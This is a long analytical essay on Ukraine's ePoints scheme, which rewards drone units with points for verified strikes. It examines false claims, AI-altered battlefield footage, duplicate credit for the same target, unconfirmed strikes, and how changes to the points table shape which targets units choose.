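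A 40% rejection rate could come from a completely honest unit or a completely dishonest one. Reviewers would approve 480 claims if every claim was true and they rejected 40% of them, or if every claim was false and they approved 60% of them. Even knowing which column of the table is correct would not give us the fraud rate, because false claims include honest mistakes as well as fabrications. A pilot who mistakes a decoy for a gun adds one false claim, just as a pilot who invents a gun does.

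These percentages also cannot be applied to the national total, because Brovdi was describing some units, presumably the worst, and gave no figure for the rest.

The government could easily find the missing number by rechecking a random sample of approved claims against evidence that the first reviewer did not have, such as the full drone stream, later reconnaissance flights and footage from neighbouring units. In a sample of 400, a 6% share of false claims would produce about 24 bad ones and a 25% share about 100, a difference too large to be chance. At an hour per claim, one analyst could finish in about ten weeks. Officials could also add claims they know to be false to the queue and count how many are approved, which would measure the false acceptance rate directly.

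The December reassessment was a recheck of this kind, but it covered only one brigade, which others already suspected, so even a full account of it would not give an average for the scheme. If Brave1 has since checked a random sample, it has not published the result.

Without such a test, changes in the rejection rate are also hard to interpret. The rate might fall because units are more careful, because auditors now stop weak claims before they reach Kyiv, or because overworked reviewers are approving more of what they see. In the last case, the approved total would become less reliable even as the rejection rate seemed to improve.

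### Invented and AI-made footage

The most serious public allegation of fabrication against the scheme, the StrikeVidMarket video, is almost certainly made up. Russian Telegram channels and automated accounts on X circulated it as a report by Ukrainian journalists. Its makers alleged that soldiers submitted fake clips from the StrikeVidMarket website, sold their drones and used their points to order new ones. The story depends on those sales because ePoints buy equipment for a unit, and a corrupt soldier would have to sell it to make money.

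Ukrinform traced the first reports to a Telegram channel that impersonates Ukraine's 79th Air Assault Brigade. Fact-checkers had caught the channel spreading false claims before. Ukrinform found no working website called StrikeVidMarket and no mention of one in public search engines. The video mixes real strike footage with clips from Brave1 Market.

The missing website is better evidence against the StrikeVidMarket video than the state agency's general assurances about DELTA, because anyone can check whether the site exists. The probably synthetic voice is weaker evidence, because people can also narrate a true story with a synthetic voice. The story lacks credibility because its makers offered no site, no witness and no fake clip that had earned points. The video therefore gives no reason to think that any unit is dishonest, though this doesn't prove that every unit is honest.

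There is much firmer evidence that soldiers' supporters, and perhaps soldiers themselves, fake other kinds of battlefield video. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos from Russian sources between 1 June and 30 August 2026. They show Russian soldiers raising flags in places Russian forces had not taken. Commercial detection software flagged only 10 of the 35 with high confidence, and the institute's analysts found that it sometimes misses alterations a trained person can plainly see.

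The way these videos are faked matters for strike claims. The makers often start with genuine footage of the village and insert a soldier with a flag, so analysts who match the buildings to a map will find that the location is correct and have to examine the inserted figure instead. In one video the soldier was improbably tall and then disappeared. In another the flag melted into a roof. Some makers pan and zoom so that the figure is visible only briefly.

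A drone unit could in principle do the same with footage of an empty field from a real flight. The coordinates, time and crew number would be correct, and only the target would be false. An FPV clip might be easier to fake, because the target may fill the picture for only a second or two, often through interference. Faking it would be much harder if reviewers compared the clip with the live stream or an observer's view.

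Most of the flag videos seem aimed at the public, but the institute thinks some Russian units may have used them to convince their own leadership that they had met deadlines. That is much closer to the motive for a false strike claim. A Russian source reported in July that the commander of Russia's northern grouping had dismissed a regimental commander and one of his battalion commanders after their unit published an altered video.

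Another unit involved, the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade, appears to have exaggerated before anyone used AI on its behalf. A Ukrainian military observer reported in March that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found inflated reports of the ground it held. A Russian blogger credited it with further captures in altered videos from June. AI seems to have provided more convincing evidence for the kind of claim the brigade was already making. No comparable case involving ePoints has become public.

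### Russian troops who claim their own side's drones

Some Russian soldiers claim rewards for Russian drones they have shot down by presenting the wrecks as Ukrainian, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* (2026). This requires no video editing, though officers reportedly paint Ukrainian symbols on the wreckage. The soldiers serve in mobile fire groups, small crews who usually drive pickup trucks with machine guns and whose job is to shoot down Ukrainian drones. Their commanders often do not tell them where Russian drones will be flying, and the crews struggle to tell the two sides' aircraft apart, so they fire at whatever comes over.

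In October 2026 the Yamalo-Nenets district in northern Russia offered reservists 1 million rubles, about $11,700, for shooting down an enemy drone, according to The Moscow Times' *Northern Russia’s Yamalo-Nenets Offers 1M-Ruble Bounty for Downed Drones* (2026). An ePoints claim earns equipment for a unit, whereas this reward gives the reservist a direct financial reason to say the drone he hit was the enemy's, even if it wasn't.

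The evidence for the false trophies is thin. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, was summarising an April article in The Moscow Times, an independent Russian newspaper, which drew on Russian military channels. One of those channels published a photograph of a Russian serviceman with a damaged Molniya, a Russian drone. The photograph supports the claim that Russian drones end up as trophies, but it doesn't show how many crews collected money for them or who painted which drones. Pro-war Russian channels have little reason to invent a story that embarrasses their own troops, which makes the basic complaint more believable.

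If the reports are accurate, a single claim can involve both honest error and fraud. The crew shoots down a friendly drone by mistake, and someone paints it afterwards, having realised that the mistake is worth money or that admitting it would bring punishment. As long as the officials who pay cannot tell friendly drones from enemy ones, a reward for every downed drone also gives the crew less reason to identify the next one before firing.

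Russian commanders now require some of these crews to film their work. A fighter in the Tula region, south of Moscow, told the newspaper Kommersant that the driver of his truck records each engagement on a phone, according to The Moscow Times' *Российских охотников за дронами обязали снимать на телефон свою работу для отчетов* (2026). The videos go into reports that account for the ammunition used, and the order may have nothing to do with false trophies. It would do little to stop them, because a phone video from the ground can show that a crew fired and a drone fell, but at that distance it will rarely show whose drone it was.

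## One target claimed or struck more than once

The scheme can award points twice for one result even when nobody has lied or misread a video. Two units may each film the same burning truck, or a crew may hit a tank that another crew destroyed the day before. The footage is real in both cases, but the Russian army has lost only one vehicle.

### Three ways a claim can be new

A video is new if nobody has submitted that recording before. An event is new if nobody has claimed the strike in the recording before. A target is new if nobody has claimed the same soldier or vehicle before.

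Two units can claim the same strike with different videos if their observer drones film one explosion from different sides and each unit uploads its own recording. A unit can also claim a new strike on a target that has already been counted. If its drone dives into a tank that burned out yesterday, the strike is real and nobody has claimed it, but another unit already has the points for the tank.

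Software can catch most repeated videos. It finds an exact copy almost instantly, and video websites routinely detect cropped or compressed copies.

Repeated events are harder to catch because reviewers have to match strikes by time and place. October's roughly 8,300 approved claims a day make about 34 million possible pairs. A computer can check these quickly if someone decides how close two strikes must be to look suspicious. Some duty officers type coordinates by hand, so two reports of one strike may differ by a minute or a hundred metres, and a narrow limit would miss them. A wider limit would also flag separate strikes, since several soldiers in an assault group may be killed in the same field within minutes. If reviewers then dismiss the second death as a duplicate, they reject a true claim.

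Repeat claims for the same target are the hardest to detect. The earlier claim may be weeks old, the vehicle may have moved, and one burnt tank looks much like another of the same model. The Russians may also have repaired the vehicle between strikes. If a tank loses a track in March and returns to the front in April, destroying it in April is a new result. Reviewers therefore need to know whether an earlier claim counted the tank and what condition it was in just before the latest strike.

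Oryx's *Attack on Europe* (2022), a public list of equipment losses compiled from photographs and videos, faces the same problem. Its compilers try to remove duplicates and leave out derelict equipment. If one side captures a vehicle and then loses it, they list it only as a loss for the original owner. Because the list counts objects, a second strike on a wreck doesn't add to it, though it can add to the Ukrainian ministry's total of hits. However, the list can't be used to audit the scheme. Its compilers say real losses are significantly higher than those listed, so a gap between the two totals could come from duplicates or from losses nobody photographed.

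DELTA keeps a history for each target, but this would help Ukraine's reviewers only if every claim pointed to the right record. According to Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, a record begins with coordinates, a time, images and the name of the user who reported the object. Other crews add what they see, and analysts refine the entry. But troops add more than 8 million objects to DELTA's map each month, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. That is about 40 times the number of strikes confirmed in June 2026. Some of those objects are probably vehicles that had already been recorded somewhere else.

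Checking claimed strikes against a second set of reports might also expose duplicates, though no public account describes Brave1 doing this. BRDO's *The Ministry of Defence launches digital reporting on enemy damage in Army+* (2025) describes units reporting the previous day's damage through Army+, a military app that takes its data from DELTA and identifies equipment by a QR code. Analysts at the Defence Ministry's Situation Centre check these reports, so two separate teams may review some strikes.

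### What soldiers have described

A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. The BBC had contacted more than a dozen units and received mixed responses. Dymytro also objected to the scheme on moral grounds. That doesn't discredit his account, but the published version names no units and gives no numbers.

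Stun, the drone commander in the Achilles regiment, told Barker how units argued over credit. When several had attacked one vehicle, they would dispute in chats who "got the actual hit". Some said "That was our target!" and others "We were the first to hit it!" Neither claim establishes who did the damage. A unit may have watched a tank all morning without hitting it, and the first drone to hit it may only have scratched the armour.

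Denys N., the pilot in the 152nd Brigade, joked to Shevko, "You can't kill the same Russian five times." He was talking about fights in which artillery, drones and mortars all engage one target. Artillery now earns points too, so different branches of the army could claim the same death.

These accounts show that disputes occur, but not how often. Even a low rate would matter, because so many points are awarded. Brave1 awarded 914,101 points in May 2026, according to Petrov. If 1% of them were for duplicates, units would have gained enough to buy about 7,000 basic attack drones at June 2025 prices.

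### One tank, three claims

Imagine that unit A damages a tank, unit B destroys it, and unit C later strikes the wreck and claims to have destroyed it. The payment depends on what the reviewers compare each video with:

| Rule | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each video alone | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Pay only for added damage | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Pay only the unit that destroys the tank | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
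| Pay only the unit that hits first | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A reviewer who judges each video alone could easily approve all three claims. Unit C's video shows a drone hitting a tank, and the observer's video shows a burnt-out tank afterwards, but the videos may not show that the tank was already burnt out when the drone arrived. The extra 60 points would buy 46 basic drones.

Awarding points only for added damage avoids this. Suppose the tank has a value of 0 when intact, 20 when damaged and 40 when destroyed, and each unit earns the value after its strike minus the value before it. The points for destroying the tank then add up to 40 however many units take part, because each unit is credited only for the damage it adds. If the Russians repair the tank after unit A damages it, its value returns to 0, and unit B earns the full 40 for destroying it. With unit A's 20, the total is 60, which is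 reasonable because the Russians lost the use of the tank for a while and had to repair it.

A weakness of this rule is that one unit's points depend on whether reviewers judged an earlier claim correctly. If they wrongly believed that unit A had damaged the tank, they would award unit B only 20 points for destroying it, even though it was intact when unit B struck. Accepting the false claim would take points from an honest unit as well as giving them to the wrong one.

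The other two rules are simpler but create bad incentives. If only the crew that destroys a tank earns points, a crew may wait for someone else to stop the tank and then finish it off. If only the first hit counts, crews earn nothing for finishing off a tank that the Russians could tow away and repair.

### Which rule the scheme uses

Ukraine has not published its rule for repeat strikes. Petrov, the BBC and Kabachynskyi report the two awards for a tank, but none explains what a second unit earns.

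A story from Red, a pilot who works with Stun, comes closest. His team had lined up to attack an armoured vehicle, but another team hit it first, so Red's team got no points. This doesn't establish that only the first hit earns points, because Red's team seems never to have struck the vehicle, in which case it would have earned nothing under any of the four rules.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers try to award points only once for each result. Fedorov told Barker that reviewers use time stamps when deciding who gets points, which would matter most when claims conflict. Stun's colleagues would also have had less reason to argue if every unit could collect full points for its own video, though they may have argued partly out of pride. In the December 2024 case, Butusov treated the repeated listing of one death as an error.

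Dymytro's complaint seems to suggest that the scheme awards points twice for the same damage, but a disabled vehicle may not be a destroyed one. Under the added-damage rule, a unit would still earn 20 points for destroying a tank that another unit had immobilised. The army may well want to reward that, because it stops the Russians from recovering the tank. His complaint would be evidence of double-counting only if units were also earning points for hitting wrecks. So the scheme probably aims to award points only once for the same damage, but it is unknown how it divides them between a unit that damages a tank and one that destroys it.

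### Shared reports and the race to hit first

Letting neighbouring units see each other's strike reports helps to expose duplicates, but Butusov warned in *Destruction rating* that it also creates competition for targets. A brigade that reads its neighbour's reports may discover that the neighbour has claimed a truck the brigade hit. It can also see where the neighbour is finding good targets and how many it has hit.

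Soldiers and commanders told Barker that the contest pushed operators to try to hit a target first, which can help because a faster strike gives a tank less time to fire or hide. But too many crews may go after the same target. Red said vehicles had become extremely rare and that when one appears "there's basically a line of drones waiting to strike it".

An example with an invented hit rate shows how points can draw too many crews to the same target. Suppose that destroying a tank earns 40 points, a drone costs 1.3 points, and each drone has a 30% chance of destroying the tank. If ten crews launch at once and are equally likely to get the credit, each can expect about 3.9 points, three times the cost of its drone. Yet the tenth drone raises the chance of destroying the tank by only about 1.2 percentage points, which is worth about half a point. No drone after the seventh is worth its cost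 to the army as a whole, but an individual crew can expect to gain by joining in until about 30 have launched.

Real crews would waste fewer drones than this, because they don't all launch at the same moment and can switch to another target. Red's team, for example, went after a log raft that the armoured vehicle had been towing.

If local and roaming drone units were ranked separately, as Butusov proposes, they would no longer compete with each other for rank, but both would still want the points for the same tank. Officials could also show each unit only those neighbours' claims that overlap with its own in time and place. That would expose many duplicates without revealing all of a rival's claims for the month, though it would miss a wreck that someone struck again a week later.

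Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles regiment, told Shevko that the trouble comes from a minority of selfish commanders "who prioritize clout over coordination", and that most units cooperate. He gave the example of a joint operation in which his unit and the National Guard's Bureviy brigade took out three vehicles, and the credit for one was in doubt. Each commander insisted that the other take the credit, and one said, "You need the drones more than we do."

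The story shows that units don't always put points first. But it is one episode, told by the head of a regiment that does well under the scheme, and a unit with drones to spare can more easily be generous. Stun's arguments also took place in that same regiment. Fedorenko's explanation could be right and the rules still flawed. Selfish commanders would exist without ePoints, but the scheme gives them more drones if they win the argument.

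### When several units share one result

The generous commanders settled their dispute, but if the unit that needed drones most took the credit, the scheme's records may name the wrong unit, even though it correctly awarded the points only once. Brave1's director told Petrov that analysts study high-scoring units for good methods and pick out low-scoring ones for improvement. Both points given away out of kindness and points won by arguing can mislead these analysts.

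Often no single unit is the right one to credit. Suppose one unit's drone breaks a moving tank's track, and another unit's bomber then destroys the tank. The bomber would have missed a moving tank, and without the bomber the Russians would have towed the tank away and repaired it. The tank's destruction therefore depended on both units, and awarding each unit points for the difference it made would give out 80 points for a 40-point tank. If instead two drones hit the tank together and either alone would have destroyed it, neither made a difference, and the same rule would award nothing.

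Game theorists have a standard way to divide such a reward, called the Shapley value. Each participant receives the average of what it would add across every possible order of joining. In both tank examples, a unit adds 40 points in one order and nothing in the other, so each receives 20. The arithmetic is easy, but reviewers would have to know what would have happened if one of the units had stayed away, which video can't show.

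Reinforcement learning has the same problem, known as credit assignment, when several models work on one task and receive a single score. A model may be rewarded when it did nothing useful, or penalized for a failure when it did its part well.

Giving all the points to one unit is simpler, but it leaves the others' help unrewarded. In Méheut and Konovalova's article, an assault regiment alerted other units to a Russian soldier's location. If one of those units had killed him and taken all 12 points, the regiment would have lost a drone and earned nothing. A regiment that cared only about its score would have kept the location to itself. The scheme awards reconnaissance points for detecting Russian equipment, so a unit that finds a tank for another unit can earn something, but Barker mentions no such award for finding a soldier.

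## Real strikes that cannot be confirmed

A regiment that finds a target for its neighbours may earn nothing because the rules credit someone else. A crew can also earn nothing for a strike the rules do cover if it can't prove what happened.

A false rejection can occur only if the crew submits a claim. A crew without usable footage may not submit one, so the reviewers have nothing to judge and make no error. The crew earns no points for a real strike in either case, but only the rejected claim appears in the verifier's records. Brovdi's auditors can also hold back a true claim at the command post because the evidence is weak, and the reviewers in Kyiv may never see it.

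Suppose a unit makes 100 real hits, has no usable footage of 20 and submits the other 80. Reviewers wrongly reject 8 of those, a false rejection rate of 10%, but 28 of the 100 hits earn nothing. Perfect reviewers would give credit for only 8 of those 28. To get credit for the other 20, the unit would need more cameras in the air.

### How many hits go unconfirmed

Brovdi told Ukrainska Pravda that 20% of hits "remain behind the scenes" because crews cannot confirm them, dev.ua reported. These hits include the deaths of soldiers inside a destroyed building. Killing five soldiers there would have been worth 60 points at October 2025 values, but the unit might get only whatever the scheme awards for hitting a shelter.

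Brovdi did not say how many of these hits reviewers rejected and how many the units never submitted. He could not have counted them the way he counts confirmed hits, so his estimate presumably rests on what crews believe they hit. Some of the soldiers they count may have survived or left the building before the strike.

A forecast he made the same month suggests that the 20% is a rule of thumb. In *Over 6,000 ruscists killed and wounded since early May*, he expected drones to account for more than 30,000 Russian soldiers in May, not counting the 18–20% of results that go unconfirmed. If that figure left out 18% of all drone hits, the full drone total would be about 36,600. Yet his forecast for the overall total, which apparently included artillery and close combat, was "34,000+". Both forecasts were minimums, so they don't strictly contradict the 18–20% estimate, but they fit it poorly.

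Official figures for November 2026 show a larger gap. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses above 68,000, and video confirmed more than 51,000 of them, according to 5 Kanal's *Defence forces set a record in the ePoints programme* (2026). About a quarter of the claimed losses had no video confirmation. That share isn't a false rejection rate, because the General Staff's total, which draws on combat reports and intelligence, should include soldiers whom drones did not hit and may also be wrong.

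### Missing footage and distant strikes

Denys N., the pilot in the 152nd Brigade, gave Shevko a recent tally for his crew: 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles. At October 2025 values, the infantrymen alone would have earned the crew 132 points if killed, enough for 101 basic attack drones at June 2025 prices. But crews often lack one of the two required videos. The attack drone's video may cut out before impact, the observer drone may be in use correcting artillery fire, or the terrain may hide the result. Shevko does not say how many of the 21 targets earned the crew no points.

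Clips that end in a flash and then static are much easier to get than footage of the damage. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer that August called video proof "no problem", but the columnist was describing the first kind.

Distance makes the damage even harder to film. Rostyslav, who serves in the 411th "Yastruby" drone regiment, told Shevko that his unit flew 10 and sometimes 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, but that "with no ability to confirm, those missions don't count". A small camera drone has to reach the target, stay long enough to film it and fly home on one battery, while the attack drone only has to get there.

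Rostyslav spoke in June 2025. In September 2026, Ukrainian units made more than 11,000 confirmed hits over 20 kilometres beyond the line of contact. 5 Kanal's *Defence forces hit a record number of Russian air defences and radars in September* (2026), citing Defence Ministry figures, reported that this was the first month above 11,000. One of the strikes hit an air defence system 552 kilometres away. RBC-Ukraine's *Right on target?* (2026), which was not specifically about ePoints, reported that those who confirm strikes inside Russia use open-source evidence as well as recorded footage. Distance alone therefore no longer rules out confirmation. But these totals include only confirmed strikes, so they can't show whether a crew like Rostyslav's still loses most of its results.

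Units can now also earn points for proving that they found some distant targets, whether or not anyone later confirms a strike. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ranks its drone units on how deep they see* (2026) describes awards for verified detection of air defences, radars, artillery and armour more than 15 kilometres behind the line. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reported that the government later removed the distance restriction for reconnaissance of drone crews.

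A unit short of camera drones struggles to prove its strikes, and so struggles to earn the points for more of them. Two equally accurate units could end up with different point totals for this reason alone. Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a drone assault company, told Shevko in June 2025 that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned, including the Mavics that crews use to film results.

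### The cost of proof

Crews can recover some of the missing points by putting more effort into filming. They can keep an observer drone over the target during the attack, which takes another aircraft and usually another pilot, or send a drone back afterwards, as Brovdi's auditors sometimes require. Either way, the crew may lose the camera drone, and it can't search for the next target while it is filming.

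If a crew spots a soldier crossing a field but waits five minutes for an observer to film the strike, the soldier may reach a trench. None of the pilots Shevko quotes describes doing this, but the scheme gives crews a reason to. Strikes are probably harder to confirm in summer, since leaves that hide a soldier from the attack drone also hide the result from the observer. Brovdi complained in May that the greenery was "seriously getting in the way".

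Some of this effort helps the army anyway. A second flight may show that a gun still works and needs another strike, or that it is out of action and the next crew does not need to use a drone on it. The flight is closer to waste when everyone at the command post already knows the result and its only purpose is to satisfy a reviewer.

The unit and the army can therefore value the same flight differently. Suppose a crew has probably killed a soldier, and a second flight would raise the chance of confirmation from 20% to 70%. If a confirmed kill earns 12 points, the second flight gains the unit 6 points on average, enough for more than four basic drones. The army gains only what it learns from the footage, because filming the soldier doesn't change whether he was killed, and the points only affect which unit gets the drones.

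### Paying for strikes or for videos

An unfilmed strike normally earns nothing, so it is close to correct to say that the rules reward videos of strikes rather than strikes. This becomes a serious criticism if the scheme leads crews to pass over an important target in favour of one they can film.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this could happen. The point values are those for killing an infantryman and a drone pilot in October 2025:

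| | Near infantryman | Distant drone pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the strike succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of confirming a success | 90% | 20% |
| Points if confirmed | 12 | 25 |
| Expected points per attempt | 5.4 | 2.5 |

The expected points for each attempt are the three numbers above multiplied together. The points table gives more than twice as many points for the drone pilot as for the infantryman, but an attempt on the infantryman earns more than twice as much on average. An attempt on the pilot earns more only if the crew can confirm more than about 43% of its successes against distant pilots. The cost of the drones could widen the gap. If the near attack uses a basic drone at 1.3 points and the distant one needs a drone with a thermal camera at 4.5, the unit gains an average of about 4 points on each near attempt and loses 2 on each distant one.

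Officials could correct for this by dividing each award by the chance of confirmation. A confirmed kill of a distant pilot would then earn 125 points, and a near infantryman about 13. Successful strikes on these targets would earn an average of 25 and 12 points, matching the table. However, a false claim about a distant pilot would also earn 125 points if reviewers accepted it, and they are least able to check claims about distant targets.

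Real units would behave as in the example only if they respond to points, they have some choice about what to attack, and some targets are easier to confirm than others.

There is good evidence that some strikes are harder to confirm than others. A soldier in an open field is easier to film than one inside a building or 15 kilometres away, and Brovdi, Denys and Rostyslav all describe results that crews could not prove.

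Some evidence also suggests that units respond to points. Shevko reports that when strikes on infantry earned few points, some teams chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Operators also regularly receive money for destroyed equipment, depending on the unit's command, according to Maksym Bohachuk, a drone battalion commander in the 59th Brigade, in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026). He did not say what proof these payments require. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026) reports that Brovdi's target of ten soldiers per crew per month counts only confirmed hits. Crews would therefore have a reason to prefer targets they can film even if the government abolished ePoints.

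The argument is weakest on how much choice units have. A crew under orders to stop an assault attacks whatever is coming. Stun, of the Achilles regiment, denied chasing points. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* quotes another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, as saying that when the Russians launch an offensive "the competition stops" and everyone works together, whatever points are on offer. Commanders have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, since a crew's own infantry would notice if it left to hunt for points. The denials are weaker evidence about quiet days, when a crew may have several targets and no urgent order. Shevko reports that some units moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, so at least some commanders had room to choose.

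The stakes were also modest for many units in 2025. Shevko wrote that many got only 20% of their drones through the scheme and the rest from the state and volunteers. If such a unit lost a third of its points by taking on targets it could not film, it would lose about 7% of its drones. A commander could reasonably accept that loss to hit the right targets. The marketplace deliveries that Averre reported for November 2026 suggest that the stakes may be higher now, but outsiders can't tell how much higher without a matching total for the other channels.

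But even if every crew ignores the points, a regiment ordered to hunt in the rear will earn fewer drones than one holding open ground, though both may do their jobs equally well. Extra central supplies could make up the difference, but only if officials know how many of the first regiment's strikes went unconfirmed.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

According to LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides* (2026), Brovdi said in May 2026 that Ukrainian forces hit Russian personnel at an average depth of no more than 1.5 kilometres from the front line. A preference for nearby, easily filmed targets could explain this figure, but the average would probably be low even without points, because infantry attacking Ukrainian positions have to come close to them.

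The ministry reported more than 12,000 hits beyond 20 kilometres in November, 21% more than in October. That puts October's figure at about 10,000, or about 4% of all confirmed hits that month. The growth suggests that the scheme has not driven units away from distant targets altogether, though they might have hit more of them if those hits had been easier to prove.

Fedorov said that officials learn from the uploaded videos which targets units hit and where, and aeronaut.media's account of his remarks adds that they also learn which drones the units used. But analysts also need to know how many strikes a unit attempted. If its confirmed distant hits fall by half, it may have attempted half as many strikes, or attempted as many and filmed fewer.

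Ukraine seems to have those records. DELTA logs every mission, including failures, and Brovdi has a record of every drone sortie since the first day of the full-scale invasion in 2022, The Guardian reported. His record starts more than two years before the scheme began, so analysts could see what crews attacked when there were no points to earn.

They could group past attempts by type of target, distance and cover, and calculate how often crews confirmed a success in each group. Then they could check whether units shifted toward targets in the easily confirmed groups after August 2025, when points became spendable in the store. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because Russian tactics changed over the same period. It would be better to compare units that depend heavily on points with units in the same sector that get most of their drones elsewhere. If points are influencing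 which targets crews choose, the dependent units should have shifted more.

The records would be even more useful if they showed whether a crew chose its target or was ordered to attack it. If crews pick targets for the footage, easily filmed targets should be much more common among those they choose themselves than among those they are ordered to attack.

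## How the points table steers units, and where it steers them wrong

Units work to a points table that sets how many points a dead soldier is worth relative to a tank, a prisoner or a delivery by robot. If those ratios are wrong, a unit can earn drones honestly for work the army needs less than something else, even with perfect footage and perfect reviewers.

### How the values have changed

At the launch in August 2024, killing a Russian soldier earned 2 points. The award rose to 6 in October 2024 and to 12 in May 2025, according to Barker, although Shevko gives the starting value as 3. Officials also added new kinds of work and raised the awards for particular threats:

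| Date | Change | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A killed soldier goes from 2 points to 6 | Units were neglecting infantry |
| May 2025 | A killed soldier goes from 6 points to 12 | Russia was attacking in small groups on foot |
| September 2025 | Supply runs by ground robots start to earn points | Robots can replace soldiers on dangerous trips |
| By October 2025 | A capture earns 120 points | Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange |
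| March 2026 | Snipers, mobile air defence crews and army aviation join, and new ways of using drones earn a multiplier | Effective tactics should spread faster |
| April 2026 | A killed drone operator earns twice as much as an infantryman | Killing operators early keeps their drones on the ground |
| 4 December 2026 | A jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone earns five times as much as a propeller-driven Shahed | Crews should intercept more jet drones |

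dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program* reported the September decision, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the March changes in *Updated e-Points system*. The fivefold rate, which applies to short-range air defence units, comes from Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. If a crew brings down half of the propeller drones it fires at but only one jet in ten, the two now earn it the same on average.

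Point values depend more on the army's needs than on the target's price. The 59th Brigade earned 100 points for downing a Russian Mi-8 helicopter worth millions of dollars, according to *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (Low, 2026), which reproduces a Telegraph report by Iona Cleave. Capturing one private earns more than that. Evacuating a wounded soldier by ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position, according to *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026).

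Some awards depend on the method as well as the result. Units can earn points for hitting targets with AI-assisted guidance, and the March multiplier gives extra points for innovation. Rewarding a method makes sense if it works and other units copy it, but if nobody does, the scheme has only given extra points for novelty.

A soldier's value had reached 12 points by early June 2025, although Digital State UA and Laichter date the doubling to September. Shevko gave the value as 12 on 8 June, and Barker valued a strike on two soldiers on a motorcycle on 19 July at up to 24 points. A further doubling in September would have raised a soldier's value to 24, but Petrov reported that Brave1's director still gave it as 12 in mid-2026. September may be when the government formally approved or announced the increase.

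### Is a tank worth 40 points or 8?

The disagreement over tanks is harder to resolve. In spring 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico: Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. On 12 June, Brovdi announced in a video that a tank would earn only 8 points and a multiple-launch rocket system at most 10, down from as many as 50, according to Low (2025), citing Business Insider. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* (2025) also listed a tank at 8 points that August.

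Yet NTSA, an American association for military training and simulation, reported that Giorgi Tskhakaia, an adviser to the digital ministry, told a conference on 16 July that a tank was worth 40 points. Barker gave the same figure in October, as did the Telegraph in January 2026 and Brave1's director in mid-2026.

Both sources for the lower figure are connected to the unmanned systems forces, a branch of Ukraine's military. Brovdi commands the branch, and the Inquirer's columnist was visiting a battalion of its 59th Brigade. The branch may have used its own table for a while, or the government may have cut the value and then restored it. The columnist may also have just repeated Brovdi's number. The figure of 40 is much better supported for late 2025 and 2026, but the value in the summer of 2025 remains uncertain.

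The choice matters because units compare targets with one another:

| Table | Soldier killed | Tank destroyed | Soldiers equal to one tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, if a tank already earned 40 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Spring 2025 | 6 | 40 | 6.7 |
| Brovdi, June 2025 | 12 | 8 | 0.7 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 40 | 3.3 |

A crew choosing between a tank and a soldier would earn more points for the soldier under Brovdi's values, but more for the tank under all the others.

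The two figures for killing a drone pilot, 3.2 and 25 points, probably differ because the award was raised. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, complained in Shevko's article that killing a skilled Russian drone operator earned 3.2 points while killing an infantryman earned 12. Brovdi announced the 25-point award four days after the article appeared.

In April 2026 the ministry presented the double rate for drone operators as new, but the earlier values, 25 points and 12, already gave operators slightly more than double. The operator's value may have dropped in between, or the ministry may have been promoting an existing ratio alongside its new awards for finding drone crews. Outsiders can't tell which, because the values are now classified.

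### Targets that earned too much or nothing

The most serious distortion came in the scheme's early months, when, according to Shevko, some teams chased armoured vehicles and neglected the infantry. The army's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, met leading drone commanders every month, and one of these meetings led to the increase to 6 points after heated debate.

Shevko names no unit that let infantry through, but officials acted more than once as though the problem was real. Even after the value had doubled again, Brovdi said in his June video, "We need to stimulate pilots to orient themselves toward destroying personnel." A commander has little reason to invent that criticism of his own pilots. His remark does not establish that points caused the neglect, though, because a pilot might prefer an armoured vehicle for the gun and eight men it carries.

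Karpiuk thought the correction had gone too far. He complained that units no longer had a reason to find the Buk, Tor and S-300 air defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's scarcest aircraft and drones, while the scheme rewarded killing "the guy on crutches shifting between trenches". His complaint was about relative point values, and units seem to have kept attacking air defences afterwards. ArmyInform's *Record ‘ePoints’* (2026) reports that they struck about 130 air defence and radar systems in December 2025.

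Destroying a target that isn't in the table earns no points, however useful it might be. Soldiers complained to Barker that some valuable Russian equipment had no points attached. One such target was the log raft that Red's team attacked after losing an armoured vehicle to another crew. Russian troops use rafts to cross rivers. "We burned it," Red said, but there were "no points for rafts". The attack is also evidence that crews don't act only for points.

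Shevko also alleges that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and that some moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions vulnerable. He gives no names or numbers for either allegation. Oleksiy T., a developer he quotes, asks whether a sector that produced few kills last month will be short of drones if the Russians attack there next month, but cites no case where this has happened.

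Officials have since tried to encourage units to share targets. Under what Fedorov calls "Uber targeting", a reconnaissance unit marks a target on a map, a different unit's drone hits it, and the reconnaissance unit earns points. That weakens the motive for keeping a target secret, but a unit with its own attack drones may still earn more by hitting the target itself.

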